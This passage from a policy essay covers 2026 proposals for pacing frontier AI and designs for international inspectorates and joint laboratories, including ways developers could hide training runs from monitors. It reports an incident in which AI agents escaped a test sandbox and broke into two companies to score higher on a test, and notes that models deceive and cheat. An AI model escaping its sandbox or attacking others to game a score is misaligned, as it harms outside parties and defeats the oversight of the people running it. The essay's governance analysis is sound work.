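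Amodei's coalition would ask for political support rather than inspections. A closer precedent is CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc during the Cold War.

Amodei gave the details in June 2026 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Members of the coalition would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with each other, coordinate their safety rules, defend each other against hostile uses of AI, and reject AI-powered repression at home. Each state would keep full authority over its own affairs. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and admit other countries as they met its standards, ideally until the whole world had joined. Amodei did not say who would decide whether a country had met the standards and so could share in the chips.

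In the same essay, Amodei proposed a national regulator modelled on the FAA. Models above a compute threshold, for which he gave no number, would have to be tested for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Either a public agency or private evaluators licensed by the government could run the tests. The government could block or reverse a release, with protections against political favouritism.

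The private option has a bad precedent in aviation. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work of certifying aircraft, and investigators criticised that arrangement after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Amodei's evaluators would at least work for someone other than the developer. But if developers could choose among several licensed firms, those firms would have a reason to be lenient.

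Amodei also wrote that the most powerful systems might soon look less like aeroplanes and more like nuclear materials that someone could turn into weapons, and that governments might then need more aggressive measures. OpenAI had proposed an IAEA for that situation in 2023. Amodei did not say what the measures would be, because he thought it too early to design them. He argued that a law written before the risks are clear can impose useless requirements and miss the real dangers. He had seen this in Anthropic's safety policy, where he expected the least important rules to require most of the compliance work.

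That view also explains Anthropic's conduct over SB 1047. In July 2024 the company asked California to drop the planned state agency and to punish developers mainly after a catastrophe, rather than for poor precautions beforehand. After the legislature amended the bill, Amodei wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, a more favorable view than OpenAI or Google expressed. Two years later he wanted the government to be able to block a release. He says the evidence changed in between, above all when an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, proved very good at finding security flaws. Lehane gave much the same explanation for OpenAI's change of position, but Anthropic had meanwhile supported the state transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois.

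### The employees' letter

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident shook Altman, who said the world might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt.

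A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had more than 1,100 signatures at first, more than 1,200 within a day (Nolan, 2026), and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who had signed OpenAI's 2023 proposal and now ran his own company.

The signatories asked the US government to support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that they wanted mechanisms ready for later use.

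The letter's request was small, and it was right to start with verification because, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* notes, a joint slowdown depends on it. Nobody had the means to verify a slowdown in July 2026, and developing them would not commit any government to a treaty. The letter did not name a body, a budget or a date, but IFP, a Washington think tank, later recommended some practical steps. The United States would use its talks with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capability and to prepare verification measures, and countries with national AI institutes would work together on the same problems.

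### A plan to slow down

Amodei (2026) went further than the letter on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up AI research across the industry, including at Anthropic. The other was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents might take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

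He argued that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. Trying would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do deceive and cheat, so researchers could make good use of an extra year or two.

His plan had three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, continuing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
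- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step at once and has since begun working with embedded evaluators. This is stronger than IAEA inspection in one respect, because METR's staff would see how Anthropic trains its models as well as the finished products, while IAEA inspectors do not follow a country's scientists through their daily work. *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*, by 龙, reports a CBS interview in which Amodei was asked whether inspectors could keep up with such fast technology. He replied that they could say what pace they were able to follow, and that their answer might help set the speed limit.

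Amodei took the model from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks. The political scientist Dave Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties, which METR cannot do. Karpf also observes that Amodei was worried enough to call for a slowdown but not to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Earlier that year, Anthropic had dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safeguards, arguing that it would do little good to stop while competitors carried on.

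In his next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) partly answered Karpf's objection about penalties by outlining a federal law that would make embedded evaluators compulsory. The law would also let the government block risky training, and would require a company to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This was the first proposal from any of these executives to specify a slowdown's length in days. It also covered the use of models inside a company, which Hassabis's review before release would miss.

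Amodei also differed from OpenAI and Google on preemption. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Anthropic had similarly said in 2025 that it would prefer a single national standard for transparency but opposed blocking state laws if the federal government failed to act.

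### Cooperation with China, without chips

The international step is the least developed part of Amodei's plan. His outline names no organisation, inspectors or meeting. In November he described the step as pursuing coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and he praised the White House for setting up an incident-reporting hotline with China.

Unlike OpenAI and Google, Anthropic has lobbied for much the same policies its chief executive proposes abroad. In its paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic credited export controls with preserving democracies' lead in computing power and argued that democracies must stay ahead. Amodei's September essay asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. In November he supported three bills to tighten the controls.

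Amodei regards chip controls as part of safety policy. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he argues that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them and run the same risks with less care. In January, Hassabis estimated the lead at six months, which would give American companies at most six months to spend on safety. Extending the lead to a year through chip controls would double that limit.

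But each wait would use up part of the lead. With a six-month lead, American companies could wait 60 days three times, or 90 days twice, before a Chinese developer that never waited caught up. Better chips might restore some of the lead in the meantime. A slowdown that outlasted the lead would need China's agreement, which the controls make harder to get.

China's reaction was hostile. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the September essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". One Chinese commentator, Xiang Ligang, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to slow China down. Another, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls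 to slow AI* (2026) reports that a state-backed newspaper accused Amodei of trying to exclude China from global AI governance.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms treaties while CoCom restricted Western exports to the Soviet bloc, so chip controls need not rule out a deal with China. But those treaties left the two sides roughly equal, and Amodei wants the democracies to stay ahead. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but cites a warning that Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if they believed the American lead was about to become permanent. Amodei told CBS that the "toughest dilemma" in his plan was what to do if China did not slow down.

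### Why companies cannot simply agree to slow down

Amodei's second step raises the same antitrust problem under the Sherman Act of 1890 as a slowdown arranged by the companies' planned standards authority. The courts have left little room for a defence based on safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that a group of competitors may not decide for itself that competition is too dangerous.

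Companies cannot safely promise one another to wait 60 days before releasing a model. They have more freedom to agree on how to test one, since each company still chooses its own release date. They may also jointly ask the government for rules.

Amodei knew of the antitrust risk when he wrote the September essay. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) quotes him asking the government to mediate the companies' talks, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". A 2015 law offers a precedent by letting companies share information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust rules. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work.

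Both remarks soon appeared in a lawsuit. On 18 September, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, in a federal court in California. They claimed that the companies had agreed on 12 September to slow down, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's essay, and that subscribers would get less for their money as a result. Stan notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for rules, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

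The case looks weak on that evidence. The plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, and four executives can praise the same idea on the same day without having made one. Amodei had also written that some forms of coordination would need the government's help. But the suit could still discourage companies from talking, because a losing defendant in an antitrust case pays three times the damage it caused.

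Critics of the companies distrust the waiver. In its summary of Hanley and Rao (2026), *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". The suspicion is reasonable, since market leaders allowed to discuss their release schedules could also use that permission to protect their profits. A waiver limited to safety discussions would reduce that risk, but it would not cover the limits on progress that Amodei wants.

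A law avoids the antitrust problem, because companies that wait on government orders have not conspired. Antitrust concerns also favour an agreement between governments, because an American waiver would not bind competition authorities in Europe or China. A slowdown that companies arranged across borders could therefore be legal in one country and illegal in another.

### Musk's referee

Musk has warned about AI for longer than most of his competitors. In September 2023, after a closed meeting of technology executives and US senators, he told reporters that the industry needed a referee. He explained the idea at the Bletchley summit that November, saying he hoped for an independent third party that could observe the leading AI companies and sound the alarm if it had concerns.

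The referee Musk proposed could watch and warn but, unlike a football referee, could not enforce the rules. That role is close to what IAEA inspectors do, but Musk did not say who would receive the warnings or whether the referee would be national or international.

| Question | Suleyman's panel, 2023 | Amodei's plans, 2026 | Musk's referee, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is covered? | The state of AI and its risks | Models above a compute threshold; AI used to build stronger AI | Leading AI companies |
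| Who joins? | Governments, advised by independent experts | The United States, then a coalition of democracies; coordination with China where possible | Not specified |
| What powers? | To assess and report | National power to block releases and risky training; none for an international body | To observe and raise the alarm |
| How does it check compliance? | It has no rules to check | Outside tests and embedded evaluators; no method for China | Observation, by no stated method |
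| What happens to violators? | Nothing | A blocked model at home; no chips for countries outside the coalition | Bad publicity |
| First steps and dates? | Proposed for the Bletchley summit | Anthropic admits evaluators; no date for the international step | None |

Musk's AI company has a mixed record on regulation. He founded xAI, now part of SpaceX, in March 2023, the same month he signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause. In August 2024 he supported SB 1047 even though it would have applied to xAI, while OpenAI and Google were resisting it. A year later xAI signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, but not the chapters on transparency and copyright.

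In practice, xAI gave outsiders less to observe than its rivals did. It missed its own May 2025 deadline for publishing a finished safety framework, and in July it released Grok 4, then one of the most capable models, without the usual report on safety tests. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the company. At the end of 2025, it sued California over a law that requires developers to describe their training data. Even without a referee, xAI could have provided much of what Musk had asked for by publishing its test results.

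In September 2026, he responded to Amodei's essay by posting "Dario is right" and repeated that AGI is a greater risk to humanity than nuclear weapons, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). The post led to SpaceXAI being named as one of the defendants in the antitrust suit. A year earlier, xAI had itself sued Apple and OpenAI, accusing them of working together against competitors (Fortune, 2025).

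### Executives who wanted no such body

Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer and then Meta's chief AI scientist, rejected the whole approach. He told the Financial Times in October 2023 that regulating AI research was counterproductive and that the leading companies wanted regulatory capture under the guise of safety. He thought the debate about existential risk was premature until someone had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat. On social media, he accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying that would leave a few companies in control of AI.

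LeCun wanted research to stay open, so that many countries, universities and small firms could build on it and check one another's work. He favoured rules for products that use AI over rules for research. Anyone with these views would worry more about an international inspectorate than a national one, because researchers can avoid a mistaken national rule by working in another country. Meta also had a commercial interest in openness, since it gave its models away and licensing would have made that difficult.

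His argument that regulators would be preparing for machines that might never exist no longer held by 2026. AI agents were by then breaking into companies that nobody had told them to attack, and AI was doing a growing share of AI research. His argument about concentrated power has held up better. An inspectorate that had to stop dangerous models from spreading would eventually have to forbid developers to publish some of them, which would benefit companies that sell access to closed models.

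The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm later helped launch Leading the Future, added a geopolitical objection in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He thought the greatest danger was that China would win the AI race, and he wanted American companies to build as fast as they could. Amodei shares this fear but concludes instead that the lead is worth having partly because it gives more time for safety work.

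David Sacks, a technology investor and adviser to President Trump, said in August 2026 that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driving licences and are notorious for their queues. Fortune (2026) replied that many industries thrive under safety regulation. Amodei answered that the effect of regulation depends on its content. He thought it too simple to expect regulation to slow technology down and help incumbents, as people in Silicon Valley tend to, or to restrain corporate power, as people elsewhere tend to.

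## Whether an inspectorate or joint laboratory for AI could work

The executives mostly left others to work out how a world body for AI would operate. Researchers have since designed several such bodies, with figures for thresholds, inspectors and budgets. Those figures help show whether inspectors could catch a developer that cheated and whether a joint laboratory could get its rivals to stop.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

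*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. Governments would agree on minimum safety standards, and each would write them into national law and have a regulator enforce them. The organisation would then audit each country's law and its regulator's ability to enforce it. Certified countries would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

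The suggested standards include licences for training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, for the companies that train such models, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A country that could not afford its own regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies.

International aviation already works much like this, but Trager and colleagues made the penalty more reliable by letting a country keep its certificate only if its own laws contained the trade bans. Governments often hesitate to punish a breach because each hopes that another will bear the cost. Under this rule the bans would apply by default, and a government that wanted to spare a trading partner would have to change its law and risk its own certificate. Trager and colleagues concede that if one very large market left, others could follow.

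The plan's import ban would deprive a laboratory of its foreign customers, whereas the forum Altman described in July 2026 would have withheld technology from countries but put little pressure on the laboratories. American officials would inspect OpenAI and Google, so neither company would have to admit foreign inspectors. But the organisation would have to trust each leading country's regulator to be strict with some of that country's most valuable companies. Customs officers would also struggle to enforce the import ban, because a car part designed with an uncertified model looks like any other.

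### How visible a large training run is

Most of the designs use computing power to decide which projects to control, so they depend on how conspicuous a large training run is. Take a run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 1047. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at a precision common in training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose each delivers 40 per cent of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴:

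10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

Finishing in 90 days would take about 32,000 chips. If each uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site would draw about 45 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes.

Almost all that electricity turns into heat, which is hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, mainly by their cooling equipment. A 10 MW AI data centre fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs tall cooling towers or large chillers. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. In a test, one image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below that size.

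Satellite images can locate a large facility but reveal little about its use. Steady power use doesn't identify a data centre either, since Bitcoin mines, smelters and chip factories also draw power steadily day and night. But there are few candidates to check. One estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite put the number of data centres above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide in 2023, although it probably missed some in China. The IAEA covers about as many sites in a year, so visiting every large data centre would be a similar amount of work.

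### How a developer could stay out of sight

The 45 MW figure assumes one site, 90 days and today's algorithms. A developer trying to hide could change any of these, and algorithms will improve anyway.

| The run of 10²⁶ operations, or its equivalent | Chips | Power at each site | What an observer could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site, 90 days | 32,000 | 45 MW | Large cooling towers or chillers |
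| One site, 360 days | 8,000 | 11 MW | Close to the limit of reliable detection |
| 32 sites, 90 days | 1,000 at each | 1.4 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel |
| One site, 90 days, algorithms 10 times better | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | Too small for reliable detection |
| One site, 90 days, algorithms 100 times better | 320 | 0.45 MW | Ordinary commercial air conditioning |

Better algorithms may be the hardest problem. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the cost of the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If the amount of computation fell at the same rate, the last two rows of the table would show the position after two and four years. Each time an authority lowered its threshold to match, it would have to monitor more developers working in smaller buildings.

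Spreading a training run over many sites slows it down, because the chips have to exchange results over long distances. But *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) assumes that developers will learn to do it with little slowdown, and concludes that inspectors must cover small data centres too. That assumption is the prudent one for a treaty that has to last.

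A threshold on initial training also misses much of what now makes models capable. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, noted in early 2025 that progress had come to depend heavily on reinforcement learning after the initial training and on letting models compute for longer before they answer. A developer could download an open model that someone else trained lawfully and improve it in a run below the threshold. Much of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into generating trial answers, which looks a lot like the work of answering customers' queries.

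The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) deals with this by setting a separate limit of 10²³ operations for training an existing model further, compared with 10²⁴ for training a new one. Other designs are far more permissive. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that four set numerical limits, above which training runs would be banned, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. This thousandfold disagreement about where the danger begins is a serious problem for anyone drafting a treaty.

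*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines restricting research on better algorithms, as well as large training runs, to slow the fall of the threshold. Inspectors would find ideas harder to monitor than buildings, but they could watch the computers researchers need to test their ideas and the few people who can currently advance the frontier. Inspection would become harder as AI systems took over more of the research.

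### Finding the chips and checking their work

An inspectorate would start with a register of chips. New chips are easy to track because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print their finest features, and three companies make the special memory. Inspectors at these factories could record each chip and track it to its data centre.

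Chips already in use are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest but would still leave about a million unaccounted for. That is about thirty times the number needed for the run of 10²⁶ operations. If an agreement took effect tomorrow, a government could keep some of these chips out of the register, and owners who tried hard enough might keep data centres of 10,000 to 100,000 chips hidden.

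A register shows where the chips are, and inspectors then need to know what the chips compute. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, named after a Google DeepMind model, designed a method that combines three kinds of records:

- Software built into each chip saves a fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It does so at random moments, since the owner could otherwise swap in harmless weights just beforehand.
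- The data centre's owner keeps a record of each training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors ask for the record that matches a fingerprint and repeat parts of the training to check that it produces those weights.
- The register lists each chip's owner. Inspectors pick chips at random, compare serial numbers and look for signs of tampering.

A small team of inspectors could detect a forbidden run by checking chips at random. If 32,000 of the world's 20.2 million chips take part in the run, a randomly chosen chip has a 0.158 per cent chance of being one of them. The probability that *n* checks all miss is roughly (1 − 0.00158)ⁿ, which falls to 10 per cent after about 1,450 checks. Repeating that every 90 days means about 5,900 checks a year. Shavit expects an inspector to manage 1,000 chips a year, so six inspectors could do all the checks.

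For a run of 10²⁴ operations, which takes 320 chips, the same odds would require about 590 inspectors. Shavit estimated that a run of 10²⁵ operations would require 232 inspectors, assuming faster chips and a deadline of 30 days after the run ends. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021, so staffing is a manageable problem, at least for large runs. But the calculation assumes a complete register, because inspectors cannot select a chip they do not know about. Many older chips also lack the security features that the method needs. And Shavit had no reliable way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so he would have to exempt some chips at first.

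*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) favours combining methods over relying on any single one. It describes six that could back each other up: security features inside chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Inspectors could use the power meters for something close to nuclear material accounting. They would estimate how much computation a data centre had performed and subtract the amount explained by its declared jobs. As with plutonium, measurement error limits what this can show. If inspectors can estimate the total to within 5 per cent, a centre that performs 10²⁶ operations a quarter could hide 5 × 10²⁴, enough for five runs at the licensing threshold suggested by Trager and colleagues.

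Engineers have not yet built or tested much of the hardware, and Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around it until they do. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A secret site with 32,000 chips involves builders, suppliers and engineers, any of whom might talk. But if AI systems do more of the research, fewer people will know what a run is for.

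Governments and companies will also want to protect their secrets. Harack and colleagues propose that rival states jointly build and guard a neutral data centre. Each developer would first hand over a short code computed from a file containing its model or training record. Others could use the code to check that the file had not been changed, but not to read its contents. The developer would then send the encrypted file to the centre, where programs would test it and report only whether it complied. Some leading chips already have features that could support this.

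Harack and colleagues concluded in July 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but could after about five years of serious effort, perhaps sooner. Work on verification tools has been slow to attract money and attention. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, researchers at OpenAI and Google helped write an early paper calling for such tools a month before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. In July 2026, AI company employees were still asking the US government to support this work.

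Cruder checks could begin earlier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre as highly feasible within two years, because the fences and cameras are mostly in place. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as usable now, though it is labour-intensive and cannot be continuous.

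As a fallback, the draft treaty provides for switching off and monitoring any chips that inspectors cannot check. An electricity meter is enough to confirm that a data centre is shut down, so a complete halt would be easier to police than the controlled slowdown most of the executives prefer. It would also be much more expensive, because the same chips run ChatGPT and other services people use every day.

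### Counting chips and counting plutonium

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks (2026)* makes the main technical argument against the nuclear comparison, which is that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that independent experts can confirm. Under a 1987 US-Soviet treaty, for example, inspectors had to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. They could do this by measuring neutrons, because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one. No instrument gives a comparable reading for a dangerous AI model.

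Chips are easier to count accurately than plutonium because they are solid items with serial numbers. A chip register should therefore balance exactly, which plutonium accounts rarely do. But inspectors would learn little about what the chips do from counting them. The number of chips needed for a dangerous model keeps falling, while the amount of plutonium in a bomb stays roughly the same.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible equivalents for AI. It rates a shared database of public information as highly feasible, because independent researchers could build one without anyone's permission. It rates voluntary reporting by companies as moderately feasible. A compulsory inventory of data-centre hardware, the tool closest to nuclear accounting, gets a low rating because no existing authority could demand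 it. The obstacle is political, since data-centre operators presumably know what equipment they own.

The nuclear comparison is also weakest on politics. Trager and colleagues point out that the nuclear powers had a common interest in stopping other countries from getting the bomb. An AI inspectorate would first have to inspect the leading powers, and each would suspect the others' inspectors of looking for secrets. The leading powers share an interest in keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and small states. That might be enough for an agreement to limit the spread of models, but it is less likely to produce a limit on their own research.

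Arms control has dealt with such suspicion before by starting with less intrusive verification. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says that Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up agreements until the early 1970s, when the United States and the Soviet Union settled for satellites and other means that each operated itself. It proposes building an AI agency in phases, including trial audits of data centres. Satellites can already observe the construction of the largest data centres without anyone's consent, so a first agreement could cover that and leave harder questions about how the centres are used for later. But a phased approach takes time, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that AI develops much faster than international diplomacy.

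### Laboratories that work beside the companies

Designs for a joint laboratory differ most in what they would do to existing companies.

| Design | What happens to the companies | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Project (Ho and colleagues) | They continue, and the project studies safety | Access to their models |
| CERN for AI (CFG) | They continue, with a public European competitor | €30–35 billion over three years |
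| Brundage's coalition | Willing companies merge their work into it | Secure chips and data centres |
| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | They must stop developing advanced AI | A worldwide ban on training above 10²⁴ operations |

The AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues outlined would give leading researchers computers and access to advanced models, much like the safety laboratory Hassabis described in 2023. Ho and colleagues warned that the project might not get enough access to the companies' models, and that it might draw safety researchers away from the laboratories where they are most needed. Researchers who leave a company can no longer object to a release from inside, and may not learn of it until afterwards.

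CFG's *Building CERN for AI* is more ambitious and much more detailed. It responds to European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen's call for such a laboratory. CFG wants Europe to build trustworthy general-purpose AI, strengthen its economy and depend less on foreign technology. Some of the work would take place in the laboratory. Programme directors with considerable freedom would fund the rest at universities and companies, a method CFG takes from ARPA, the American defence research agency that backed the early internet.

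The first members would be the EU countries, their partners in the European Economic Area, and trusted outsiders such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. A board of member states would have the final say. Two boards of independent experts would publish reviews of the laboratory's work, one on whether it was keeping to its mission and the other on how it enlarged and released its models. Other countries could later join at lower tiers, with less access to sensitive technology. The laboratory would be a Joint Undertaking, a type of public-private partnership that EU law already allows, so it would not need a new treaty.

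CFG's budget for the laboratory averages €10–12 billion a year, eight or nine times what CERN's members pay but still far less than the companies spend. CFG itself cites Microsoft's plan to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025 alone, more than twice the laboratory's three-year budget. CFG argues that money matters less than it used to, citing the strong results the Chinese company DeepSeek achieved with relatively few resources.

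DeepSeek's success supports the idea that a late starter can catch up, but one more competitor would not slow the race. A public laboratory could still be worth having, especially if it published methods that made everyone's models more reliable. However, it would not meet Hassabis's condition for a careful approach to AGI, which is that the others stop too.

### Laboratories that replace them

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed to meet that condition by law. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations outside MAGIC, order cloud companies to block them, and restrict chip exports to countries that refused to join. According to *Taking control* (2023), the cap is meant to let MAGIC's researchers work without being drawn into a race.

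MAGIC would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and look for designs it could prove safe, stopping whenever it failed to do so. Its computers would not be connected to the internet, and staff would sign agreements not to do similar work after leaving. Singapore is one suggested location because it has good relations with both the United States and China. The first products would be narrow tools for science and medicine, and all members would share in the results.

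Enforcing the ban would be much harder than building the laboratory. By Shavit's figures, Google used 2.56 × 10²⁴ operations to train PaLM in 2022, so the cap would have outlawed repeating work that was a year old. A run of 10²⁴ operations would take only 320 of the chips in the example above, running for 90 days, which is too few to detect by satellite. MAGIC would therefore depend on an almost complete chip register and perhaps on restrictions on research. Hausenloy and colleagues say they do not address whether such a ban is politically feasible.

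In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, looks for a way to reach a single leading AI project without outlawing others. He proposes a coalition of companies and countries that starts small and grows. Its members would first work together on chips and data centres that even the most capable states could not break into. Next they would share safety research and agree on a plan for going further. They would take both steps before combining their computers and methods to build AI well beyond human level and distributing versions of it around the world.

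He puts security first because if everyone's best methods were pooled without it, spies would steal them and the most reckless buyer would get them. Starting with security also suits the companies, which want to protect their models from theft whatever they think of a joint project. Once the coalition had a large lead, it could take its time over safety, since a small rival that ignored safety would still be far behind.

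The difficult period comes before that lead exists. The leading company has the least reason to join, although it could contribute the most, and every month it stays outside makes the coalition less likely to overtake it. Brundage accepts that the idea lacks a detailed plan that fits the interests of companies and countries, and he is not certain it is the right idea. Members could at least easily verify each other's compliance with an agreement to share resources. Harack and colleagues judge that states could do so today, because they would all see what happened inside a common institution. They would still need inspectors to find out what outsiders were doing.

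### Copies, companies and armies

A model's weights are a computer file, which limits what any inspectorate can achieve. Shavit acknowledges that after a forbidden run ends, its owner could copy the weights undetectably and run the model on consumer hardware. Inspectors who arrived a month later might prove the violation but fail to recover the model. He suggests setting the trigger at a fraction of the dangerous amount of computing power, so that inspectors can catch a run while it is still under way. Better security helps protect lawfully trained models from theft. Neither measure works for a model its developer has already published, so any authority would have to decide how to treat open models, which most of the executives' proposals do not address.

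Governments regulate private companies in aviation and nuclear power, which weakens the objection that the IAEA deals with governments while private companies lead in AI. Trager and colleagues rely on such regulation. AI companies' influence over their own governments is a more serious obstacle. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* recounts that in the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against an inspection system for the treaty banning biological weapons because it feared for its trade secrets. The treaty still has no such system. AI companies have secrets at least as valuable, so a method like the neutral data centre may be necessary to get inspections accepted at all.

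Military use is harder to regulate. Trager and colleagues cover only civilian AI, because they expect arms control to take longer and because private companies do most frontier development. That was a sensible place to begin in 2023, but if a treaty exempted armed forces, a government could move a forbidden project into its defence ministry. The IAEA's exemption for the recognised nuclear powers is tolerable because they already had the bomb. A limit on superintelligence that exempted the American and Chinese militaries would not cover two of the organisations most able to build it.

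Harack and colleagues suggest that inspectors might verify data centres built into shipping containers, which an army could then move to secret locations under continued monitoring. They doubt that states could verify compliance with detailed rules for AI inside weapons, even after years of preparation. An agreement on training could therefore cover armed forces without restricting their drones and missiles. Each side would have to believe that it gained more from the other's restraint than it lost from its own, which monitoring cannot establish.

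### Who would control a single project

A successful joint project would hold more power than any company does now. Competition is dangerous when developers hurry, but it also lets rivals expose a bad model or offer a better one. If MAGIC made a serious mistake, nobody else would have the knowledge or the legal right to correct it. Hausenloy and colleagues recognise that a single centre might also make slower progress on safety because it would try fewer approaches. They consider a network of up to ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, but this would be harder to secure.

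Inspectorates raise the same concern on a smaller scale. An authority that could disable chips remotely would have power over its members' economies. Baker and colleagues would therefore require several parties to approve any enforcement action, and would monitor only projects that use thousands of chips.

Brundage wants many people inside his project to know who can change a model's goals, so that staff could quickly disprove a false statement by its leaders. He also wants to divide technical secrets among teams so that one defector cannot take them all. These aims conflict, and he concedes that too much division might make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project. He defends a single project by arguing that the alternative also concentrates power. If one company wins the race, it will answer mainly to its shareholders and one country's government, although everyone else shares the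 risk.

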